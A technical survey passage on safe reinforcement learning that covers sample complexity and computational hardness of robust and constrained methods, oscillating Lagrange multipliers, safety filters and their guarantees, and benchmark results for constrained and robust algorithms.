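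The chi-squared divergence divides each squared change in probability by the original probability. If a crash has probability p, the opponent can raise it to p + √(σp(1 − p)). With σ = 1, a crash probability of 0.01% becomes about 1%. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 samples. About nine times in ten, the samples contain no crash, and the learner estimates both p and the worst case as zero. If they contain one crash, it estimates the worst case as 3.3%. Rare events therefore have a large effect on the estimate, which may explain why this kind of robustness can need more data. Shi and colleagues' bounds match when σ is about 1. For other values, a gap remains between the number of samples their algorithm needs and the number they could prove necessary.

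How much more data a constraint requires depends on whether small violations are acceptable. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that learning with a constraint takes the same order of data as learning without one if the final policy may exceed the cost budget by ε. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the data requirement also depends on the margin ζ, the distance between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost can reach 100. A margin of 10 then multiplies the data requirement by 100, and a margin of 1 multiplies it by 10,000.

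This factor arises because the learner needs a safety margin. To be sure of staying within the true budget, it trains on a budget tightened by Δ and estimates costs to within about Δ. It can meet the tighter budget by following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which lowers its return by at most Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss within ε, Δ can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. Replacing ε with this Δ in the ordinary formula gives the last row of the table. Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor in general.

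*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reaches the same conclusions for agents that have to learn by running whole episodes. With several constraints, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), one policy has to satisfy all of them by some margin ζ, so adding a constraint can shrink the margin but never widen it. A robot might be able to stay 10 below its limit on close passes by driving slowly, and 10 below its limit on late deliveries by driving fast, while no policy stays more than 1 below both limits. If the data requirement again grows with 1/ζ², strict training needs 100 times as much data once the second constraint is added.

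Results for CVaR use a different measure, regret, which is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy over K training episodes. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK/α), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and α is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. To reach the same average shortfall per episode, a learner therefore needs about 1/α times as many episodes as a risk-neutral one, or 20 times as many when α is 5%.

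Their proof compares actions that differ only in how often they fail. Suppose two actions give a reward of 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail. One fails in 5% of trials and the other in 4%. Their mean rewards differ by 0.01, but their CVaRs over the worst 5% are 0 and 0.2. To find the better action, the agent must distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 4% one, which takes at least several hundred trials of each action. It could detect a difference of 0.2 between two means within a few dozen trials.

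Wang and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm matched the lower bound only for returns with a continuous distribution, and was worse by a factor of √(1/α) for other returns. In *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, Chen (2026) proved that the same algorithm reaches the better rate without assuming continuity, so the extra factor came from the earlier proof. But the better rate applies only to very long training. With 100 states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps and α = 5%, Chen's conditions require about 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

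*Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound for the exponential utility that grows with 1/ε². The bound also applies to a form of robust control because of the duality between risk and robustness. It contains constants that depend on the problem, so it doesn't show how much harder learning becomes with a more cautious setting.

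There is less theory on robustness and constraints together. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) showed that SAH⁵/ε² samples are enough for episodes of H steps if violations up to ε are acceptable. The regret results that Chi and colleagues review imply that SAH⁴/ε² samples are enough for an ordinary problem with episodes of this kind. The combination appears to require a factor of H more samples, but Ganguly and Ghosh's result is an upper bound, so a better algorithm or proof might remove the extra factor.

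### Computing time

Even with unlimited data, finding the best policy can take too long. In 2011 Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Limiting the variance of an agent's reward can make planning NP-hard. Suppose a robot tosses a coin. On tails it earns a fixed number of points, T. On heads it passes a row of parcels with different values and can take or leave each one. It can achieve a mean of T with zero variance only if some selection of parcels is worth exactly T. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a selection exists would solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. If all the values are small whole numbers, the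 algorithm can solve the problem quickly by adding the running total to the state. A limit on an average cost doesn't create this difficulty, because an ordinary constrained MDP can be written as a linear program and solved efficiently.

Robust problems are also NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, as Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013. Most algorithms therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the opponent chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. The designer can then use dynamic programming, with a worst case inside each update:

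V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

For total variation distance, the inner minimum is easy to find. The opponent moves probability σ from the best next states to the worst one. Shi and colleagues compute the same minimum by searching over a single number, however many states there are. Their robust planning method converges at the same geometric rate as the ordinary one, so under rectangularity, planning for the worst case slows each update somewhat but keeps the problem tractable.

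The drawback of rectangularity is extra pessimism. Suppose a robot drives through ten aisles per shift, with a crash probability of 1% in a dry aisle and 3% in a waxed one. The cleaners wax two aisles every night, but the designer doesn't know which. The robot's chance of crashing during the shift is 13%. A rectangular set can't limit the number of waxed aisles to two, so the opponent can wax all ten, and the worst-case chance rises to 26%. Shi and colleagues' results on data requirements also assume rectangularity.

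In a hybrid, one search often runs inside another. A simple robust constrained method has an outer loop that adjusts the multiplier, a middle loop that improves the policy, and an inner loop that finds the worst environment for that policy. If each loop needs 100 rounds, the inner loop takes a million steps in total. Ganguly and Ghosh estimate that earlier algorithms with on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations would need at least 1/ε⁸ samples, because every iteration must evaluate a worst case. For ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ samples, compared with 100 for a method that scales with 1/ε².

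Their own algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and solves a linear program at each step, without a multiplier loop. But it has to add the remaining budget to the state, on a grid of 2H/ε values. With episodes of H = 100 steps and ε = 0.1, this multiplies the number of states by 2,000.

A tight constraint can increase the computation needed more than the data needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies agents that run indefinitely. In its analysis, halving the margin ζ raises the sample bound about fourfold and the number of multiplier updates 16-fold, though the 16-fold increase applies only to the paper's algorithm.

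### Why multipliers circle

Training with a multiplier may never settle on one policy, even when every step is solved exactly. The three delivery routes from earlier have mean returns of 8.5, 7.72 and 5 and crash rates of 5%, 1% and 0%, and the crash budget here is 3%. The method that Vaswani and colleagues analyse starts with the multiplier λ at zero. In each round, it finds the policy with the highest mean return minus λ times the crash rate, then raises or lowers λ in the usual way.

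Route A is best when the penalty λ is below 19.5 points per crash, and B is best when it is just above. Suppose each update changes λ by one point. While the robot takes A, λ rises to 20. B then becomes the best route, λ falls to 19, and A is best again. The method alternates between A and B forever.

The best policy takes each route half the time, which gives a mean reward of 8.11 and a crash rate of exactly 3%. Route A alone exceeds the budget, and route B alone gives up more reward than necessary. The average of all the policies so far approaches this mixture, and Vaswani and colleagues prove their guarantee for such an average. The guarantee does not cover the last policy alone, so to keep it the designer has to store all the policies and draw one at random for each episode.

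Most practical algorithms take small gradient steps instead, and these can move away from the solution. In the game xy, one player chooses x to make the product small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, with x in the role of the policy and y in the role of the multiplier. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The squared distance from the solution is then

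(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If the players take turns and each sees the other's latest move, the distance stays bounded, but they still circle the solution without reaching it.

An augmented Lagrangian method removes the problem by adding a quadratic penalty for violating the constraint, which here means adding ½x² to what the first player minimises. The update for x becomes x − 0.1(y + x), and the distance now shrinks by about 5% per step on average. The solution is still x = y = 0, so the simple method caused the circling.

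Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute oscillation in deep reinforcement learning to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy's safety, which makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong. One remedy treats the multiplier as a control problem and also adjusts it according to how long a violation has lasted and how fast it is changing. According to Zhang and colleagues, this adds settings to tune and frequently does no better than the plain update. They instead use a quadratic penalty and a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. In their theory, each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers, but in practice a neural network only approximates that policy.

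### When the worst cases disagree

The multiplier method also needs a multiplier value at which the best policy that satisfies the constraint, or a mixture containing it, scores highest on the combined objective. When such a value exists, the problem has a zero duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has this property, provided that some policy stays strictly below the constraint's limit.

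This is because policies can be mixed. Suppose route B had a mean of only 5.5. No multiplier would make B the best route, although it would be the best single route with a crash rate of at most 1%. But a robot that takes A in 20% of runs and C in the rest also crashes in 1% of runs, and it earns 5.7. Whenever no multiplier makes a policy the best choice, some mixture of other policies does at least as well. In an ordinary MDP, the designer doesn't have to store the mixture, because a single policy that randomises in each state has the same expected reward and cost.

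Adding robustness can make this argument fail, as an example adapted from Ganguly and Ghosh shows. Each morning, a robot randomly receives either one point of reward or one safety credit. In the afternoon, it chooses which of the two to earn. It must average at least one credit per day. The probability p of receiving reward in the morning may be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose the robot doesn't remember its morning and chooses the credit with probability q. It averages p + 1 − q points and 1 − p + q credits. The worst environment for credits is p = 0.6, so q must be at least 0.6 to meet the limit. The worst environment for points is p = 0.4, where a robot with q = 0.6 averages 0.8 points. This is the most a robot without memory can guarantee within the limit.

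An algorithm that merges the two aims into one score and looks for a single worst environment doesn't find this policy. The score is

points + λ(credits − 1) = 1 + (1 − λ)(p − q)

For λ below 1, the best choice is q = 0, which violates the limit. For λ above 1, it is q = 1, which guarantees only 0.4 points. At λ = 1, the score is 1 for every p and q, so the algorithm can't use it to distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) explains that standard multiplier methods may fail because of this mismatch between the worst case for reward and the worst case for the constraint.

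Evaluating the two worst cases separately solves the example but does not close the duality gap in general. The single policy that replaces a mixture depends on the transition probabilities, so it may match the mixture in one environment but not in another. Ganguly and colleagues note that other researchers have closed the gap by restricting the class of policies.

The example also shows that an agent may need memory to act optimally when a problem combines robustness with a constraint. A robot that remembers its morning can spend the afternoon earning whatever it missed, so it gets one point and one credit every day for any value of p. Memory is unnecessary in an ordinary constrained MDP or in a robust MDP with a rectangular set, but in the combined problem an agent without memory can do strictly worse. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore argue that earlier algorithms can miss the best policy because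 they search only among policies without memory.

Kitamura and colleagues avoid the duality gap with the epigraph method. The designer picks a target return y and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers, the worst-case shortfall from the target and the worst-case violation of the limit. If this minimum is zero or less, the target is achievable, and a binary search finds the highest such target. For the robot without memory, the two numbers are y − 1.4 + q and 0.6 − q. The minimum of the larger one is y/2 − 0.4, which reaches zero at y = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the correct answer. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations and assumes that they are accurate. It also must solve a new policy problem for every target, an overhead that Ganguly and colleagues criticise.

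Rectified robust policy optimisation, published in 2025, does not use the multiplier. When the policy violates a constraint in the worst case, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the reward. Its guarantee bounds the number of iterations, not the number of samples, and the algorithm reaches its best rate only if the uncertainty set is small enough. Like the epigraph method, it searches only among policies without memory.

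Ganguly and colleagues keep a single opponent but penalize only violations, with a large fixed weight, λ. In the example, the robot's score becomes its points minus λ times any shortfall in credits. With λ = 100, the best choice is q = 0.598, which falls short of the limit by at most 0.002 credits, and a larger λ reduces the shortfall further. They proved that average regret and average violation per episode tend to zero as training continues. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a learned model with reliable error estimates. The regret bound contains factors raised to the power of the episode length, so it can be enormous for long episodes. Each episode also requires solving a max–min problem that they describe as hard to solve directly, so their experiments use an approximation.

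## When a safety filter need not reduce performance

Oscillating multipliers and conflicting worst cases arise when one policy is trained for two aims at once. A safety filter avoids both by taking safety out of the training objective, so the policy learns from reward alone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training behind a perfect filter can reach the same return as the best policy that never fails. This holds even though each override interrupts whatever the policy was doing to earn reward, which is why engineers often expect a filter to reduce performance.

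### The separation theorem

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall. The failure set contains every state that must never occur, here any contact with the wall. A vehicle one metre from the wall at 10 m/s hasn't failed yet, but no action can stop it in time. The theorem therefore relies on Ω*, the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with probability one. A vehicle that brakes at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, so Ω* consists of the states in which the wall is at least that far away.

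An action is safe in state s if every next state it could lead to, however unlikely, lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ converts the proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) that is always safe, and leaves a unchanged if it was already safe. The filter in the first section, which picks the nearest safe action, is perfect if its safe set is exact.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered MDP, the agent proposes a, the environment carries out φ(s, a), and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state. The argument has three steps:

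1. Every policy is safe behind the filter. Training starts in Ω*, and every executed action keeps the agent there. This is true even of an untrained policy, so the agent never fails while it learns.
2. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged. An unsafe action has some chance of leading out of Ω*, and from outside Ω* no policy can rule out failure. A policy that never fails from any state in Ω* must therefore use only safe actions, which the filter doesn't alter.
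3. The best filtered policy therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy.

The same argument works with value functions. In the filtered MDP, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max_a { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, φ(s, a)] }

As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max_{a safe in s} { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] }

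which defines the value of the best safe policy. With bounded rewards and γ below one, it has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. A policy whose value is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that it runs behind the same filter. And because the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP, any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, under its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration. It needs no multiplier.

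The theorem doesn't depend on which safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, because the policy can learn to propose any safe action itself. The substitution does matter for a policy trained without the filter, because it hasn't adapted to the overrides. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FAITH* with a learned filter on a simple motion task. Training the policy without the filter's effects lowered the mean return from −220.6 to −230.5 and the share of safe episodes from 100% to 97.5%.

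### What the best safe policy gives up

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail, so the agent still loses any reward available only through unsafe behaviour. Of the three delivery routes described earlier, only C never crashes. A perfect filter would therefore limit the robot to C's 5 points, although A averages 8.5 and B 7.72. The filter does not reduce performance by the theorem's standard, but an owner who would accept a 1% crash rate loses the 2.72 points per run that B would have added.

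In the task that Zhang and colleagues used, a point on a line has to stay within one unit of the origin, but its reward is highest two units away. The best safe controller, which they derived analytically, returns −219.4. Ordinary training behind an exact filter reached the same return, as the theorem predicts. With a much looser filter, the return rose to −187.5, but every episode violated the limit. The loss of about 32 points is due to the safety requirement, and a better filter could not recover it.

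### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, the car must reach a target inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside the wall.

They first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and an estimate of how safe each state is. They used these to build two filters. The value filter overrides the task policy when the estimate falls below a threshold. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can safely come to a near standstill.

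Each safety filter filtered the actions of a task policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost. Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout filter had no violations in either task, and the value filter had fewer than both baselines. In Goal, both filtered policies and plain SAC reached similar returns, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. In Circle, the policy with the rollout filter earned clearly higher returns than all the others, including CPO after longer training.

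The zero violations are good evidence that the filter worked, but they are almost guaranteed when a filter can simulate the test environment exactly. The returns are more informative. The rollout filter rejects even a safe action if the learned fallback would fail to stop the car afterwards, but this extra caution evidently reduced returns little in these two tasks. The higher return in Circle goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that a filtered policy can match the best safe one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter speeds up learning by removing unproductive exploration.

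The comparison also favours the filters in several ways. The training budgets exclude the two million steps used to train the fallback policy, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies received, though one filter can serve many tasks if the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. The rollout filter has access to a simulator at every step, which the baselines lack. CPO used networks with 64 units per layer, against 256 for the SAC policies, although the paper describes model capacity as identical across methods. The results are therefore stronger evidence that filtering need not reduce performance than that it beats constrained training.

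### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists. Whether an action is safe depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If the brakes have even a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, every state in which the vehicle moves towards the wall is outside Ω*, and the only safe policy is to stay parked. Designers avoid this by leaving some events out of the model, so the filter guarantees safety only under the conditions that the model covers.

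The dynamics must also stay the same, though the filter can tolerate some changes because it considers which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If the model already includes wet floors, the filter remains safe when they become more common, although the policy it filters may no longer be the best one. But if the cleaners apply a wax more slippery than anything in the model, the filter may approve an action that leads to a crash.

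Training must start inside Ω*. Outside it, the agent may have no safe action left, and the definition of a perfect filter doesn't cover this case. A hard push can put a walking robot in such a state. For such states, Zhang and colleagues train their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm.

Finally, the result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on how long training takes. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms also have no general proof of convergence. A particular training run can therefore end with a policy that performs much worse than the best safe one.

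### When the filter has the wrong brakes

The most demanding assumption is that the filter knows Ω* exactly. A vehicle 10 m from a wall that can brake at 5 m/s² may travel at up to √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s. An engineer who doubts the brakes might design the filter for 3.2 m/s², which allows only 8 m/s. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the filter's limit is a fifth lower than necessary, and a vehicle travelling at that limit could stop 3.6 m from the wall.

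The opposite error is worse. If the filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 3.2 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 15.6 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 6 m/s. Training the policy better can't correct either error, because the trade-off between safety and performance has moved from the training objective to the design of the filter. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes the same difficulty in racing, where staying safe at a car's physical limits often requires a compromise between performance and caution.

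Information can also arrive too late. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, lists several things a filter needs, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 2 m before it starts to slow, and even with good brakes it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A filter that allows for the delay would limit the speed to about 9 m/s.

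### How real filters approximate the safe set

Reachability methods try to compute Ω* directly. They assign each state a value, the closest the agent will ever come to failure if it does everything it can to stay away. With g(s) as the current distance from failure and f(s, a) as the next state, the value satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

and the safe set contains the states with V(s) ≥ 0. For the vehicle, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The classical version needs a model of the dynamics and the limits on the controls. If there are disturbances, such as wind, it also needs bounds on them and assumes the worst at every moment.

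In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard method solves this problem on a grid of states, which gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over the vehicle's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A grid over a car's two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate has 10 billion. A sixth dimension raises this to a trillion, which takes four terabytes at four bytes per value. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions.

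Neural networks can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a network that approximates V can be wrong near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter intervenes. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate the unsafe set, so that errors are more likely to reduce performance than safety.

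A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The agent may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it can't go any further. For many robots this is a small optimisation problem whose unknowns are the controls, so a computer can solve it in real time even when the state has many dimensions.

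The hard part is finding h. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the basic versions need a model of the system and that designers don't know the largest safe set in advance. A simple choice for the vehicle is h = d − 2v, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. Keeping h at or above zero keeps the vehicle at least two seconds from the wall at its current speed. If the brakes can slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², this h is valid at speeds up to 10 m/s, but at 10 m from the wall it allows only 5 m/s, half the maximum safe speed.

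Even a barrier function with the exact safe set does not always give a perfect filter. With h = d − v²/10 and α = 1, the filter makes a vehicle 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s brake at 2.75 m/s², though the vehicle could safely continue at 8 m/s for a moment. A larger α makes the filter intervene later.

If the dynamics are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial h and prove the condition by writing expressions as sums of squares. Wang and colleagues warn that this can scale poorly with the number of dimensions and the degree of the polynomial. For an expression of degree 8, the search uses a matrix with 1,001 rows in 10 dimensions and 10,626 rows in 20.

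Engineers can also learn the barrier function h from data, but the guarantee is usually weaker. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both h and the dynamics, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. They bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, but don't reduce it to zero.

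At each step, a predictive filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, without computing the whole safe set. It needs an accurate model, a trusted end state and enough time to compute a plan at every step. Simulating one backup controller takes little computation even in high dimensions, while optimising over many plans takes more.

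A short planning horizon makes such a filter too cautious. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so a filter that plans one second ahead can approve only speeds up to 5 m/s. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters by the set of states in which each stays inactive. If the model is uncertain, the filter has to track a set of possible futures. For some ways of representing these sets, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the dimension, but approximation errors can accumulate along the plan and make the filter more cautious.

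Robust shields work with finitely many states and accept a small probability of failure. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from an uncertainty set for the transition probabilities. For every state, they compute an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent acts as safely as possible under the worst transition probabilities in the set. The agent begins with a failure budget, and the shield allows an action only if the worst-case probability of failure after it is within that budget.

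Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and an action leads a robot into a narrow aisle in 10% of cases. In the aisle, even the safest behaviour fails 5% of the time, and elsewhere the robot can avoid failure completely. The action therefore carries a 0.5% risk of failure, and the shield allows it. But if the designer has data from only ten trials, one of which led into the aisle, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of entering it extends to 44.5%. The worst-case risk is then 2.2%, and the shield blocks the action. If 100 of 1,000 trials lead into the aisle, the interval extends only to 12%, so the worst-case risk is 0.6% and the shield allows the action again.

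Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any policy that passes the shield stays within the failure budget throughout the uncertainty set, and that the shield excludes essentially no policy that does so. In their simulations, shields that did not account for the estimation error often missed the safety target when data were scarce. The robust shields met the target, but agents using them earned less reward until more data were available.

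As with a reachability grid, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, but designers can build the shield on a smaller model that keeps only the variables relevant to safety. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead shares data between similar states. This method requires an initial safe set and a known set of features that determines the transition probabilities. Its guarantee covers a set chosen in advance, and reusing the same data to search for a larger set requires a separate proof.

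Data alone can't provide the certainty that the separation theorem requires, because a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 300 samples are enough to rule out a single unseen transition at 95% confidence, but no number of samples is enough without a minimum.

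## Benchmark comparisons of single approaches

Researchers use benchmarks to compare many algorithms on the same tasks. The results can show which methods do best on ordinary tasks with ordinary amounts of training, which theorems about perfect filters or worst-case problems can't. OpenAI released Safety Gym, an early safety benchmark, in 2019. In a typical task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal and incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area. Safety Gym also defined the cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of training steps, which measures the harm an agent does while it is still learning. Safety Gymnasium, where Oh and colleagues tested their filters, extends the same idea.

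Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of tasks and disturbances, but they still tend to compare methods within only one or two families. The evidence on whether any family outperforms the others is therefore scattered across separate benchmarks.

### Eight constrained methods on planning problems

*SafeOR-Gym* contains nine industrial planning problems, such as switching power stations on and off, blending chemicals and scheduling maintenance. It tests eight constrained algorithms on eight case studies with a cost budget of 25. Almost all the case studies are deterministic, so a conventional optimisation solver can find the highest reward possible without violating any constraint. The solver's result is a point on the true frontier and shows how far the trained agents fall short of it.

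The developers first identified the undominated algorithms. To choose among these, they rescaled reward and violation to lie between 0 and 1 and computed

score = α × reward − (1 − α) × violation

for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. The best algorithm is the one with the highest score over the largest share of these values. The table gives the number of case studies in which each algorithm met the budget, was undominated, and was best or joint best.

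| Algorithm | How it handles the constraint | Met budget | Undominated | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | Constrained update | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained update | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| OnCRPO | Switches between reward and cost | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Multiplier, reuses old data | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC-PID | Multiplier with feedback control | 1 | 3 | 1 |
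| DDPG-Lagrangian | Multiplier, reuses old data | 1 | 1 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall but met the budget in only five of the eight case studies. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and limits how far each update can change the policy. In the inventory problem, OnCRPO beat every other algorithm on both reward and violations, and TRPO-Lagrangian did the same in one of the production scheduling problems. No algorithm was best on both measures across the whole benchmark.

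In three case studies, the blending problem and two production scheduling problems, no algorithm came within 35% of the solver's reward while keeping violations below 25. In such problems, a small change to an action can start another task or use up a material that a later step needs, making the whole plan infeasible. Some algorithms oscillated on the blending problem, and all of them learned slowly on the scheduling problems. These agents clearly fall short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and violations. The developers suggest combining learned policies with conventional optimisation to close the gap, but they did not test such a hybrid.

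TRPO-Lagrangian is itself called a hybrid because it combines a Lagrange multiplier with a limit on the size of updates. Both parts serve the same constrained training problem, and neither makes that problem account for risk or robustness. Its success is therefore not evidence that combining several of these aims works better than pursuing one.

The developers point out that the rescaling can also favour unsafe algorithms. Suppose three algorithms have violations of 0, 50 and 5,000, which are rescaled to 0, 0.01 and 1. The second algorithm's violations are twice a budget of 25, but the score barely penalises them. If its rescaled reward is just 0.02 higher than the first algorithm's, it scores higher for every α above one third.

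### Robust methods when conditions change

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of robust methods. It presents a software library of 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, tested under 273 disturbances. An earlier benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium (2025), disturbs observations, actions, transitions and rewards across many robot tasks. But by Chen and colleagues' count, it evaluated only four robust algorithms, and it did not cover delays between sensing and acting.

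The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with 220 disturbances. Some algorithms learn online, by interacting with the environment, and others offline, from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, then ran every policy for 20 episodes per disturbance without further learning. They rescaled returns so that, on most tasks, a random policy scores about 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100.

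Robust algorithms did better on average at every level of disturbance. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, and the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew. On the walking tasks, gravity, body shape or motor strength differs from training by 10% under the mildest disturbances and by 40% under the most severe.

The choice of uncertainty set may explain part of this decline. One of the robust methods, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's physical parameters between training episodes. On the walking tasks, it varied them by at most 10%, so every test level beyond the mildest lay outside its training range.

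The lead over standard algorithms also overstates what the robust methods add, because most of them modify a standard algorithm and some start from a better one than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with the algorithm it modifies, which they could do for ten of the 14 methods. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Type of robust method | Gain over all standard algorithms | Gain over its own base algorithm |
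|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] |
| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] |

The methods that generate possible futures have the largest gain in the first column, but that gain is about three quarters smaller in the second. All three modify the same strong offline algorithm, which already does well under shift. Online methods keep more of their gains. One possible reason is that a fixed dataset contains few examples of the test conditions, and offline algorithms are often already conservative to avoid overestimating the value of actions that the data do not cover.

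Chen and colleagues tested whether a designer can choose a method by the disturbance it was built for. They applied 22 disturbances to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once for online and once for offline methods. Among the online methods, domain randomisation came first under changed dynamics, its stated target, but also under delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that distorts its observations, came first under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the leader changed from one type of disturbance to the next. All of these tests used one robot, so the rankings may not carry over to others.

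Several disturbances at once lowered scores more than any of them alone. Under combined disturbances, the best online and best offline robust methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores, on Hopper and on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. Among single disturbances, changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay was second on Hopper, reducing the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. For the arm, moving the goal was second and reduced the score by about a quarter.

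### Robust policies that exceed a safety limit

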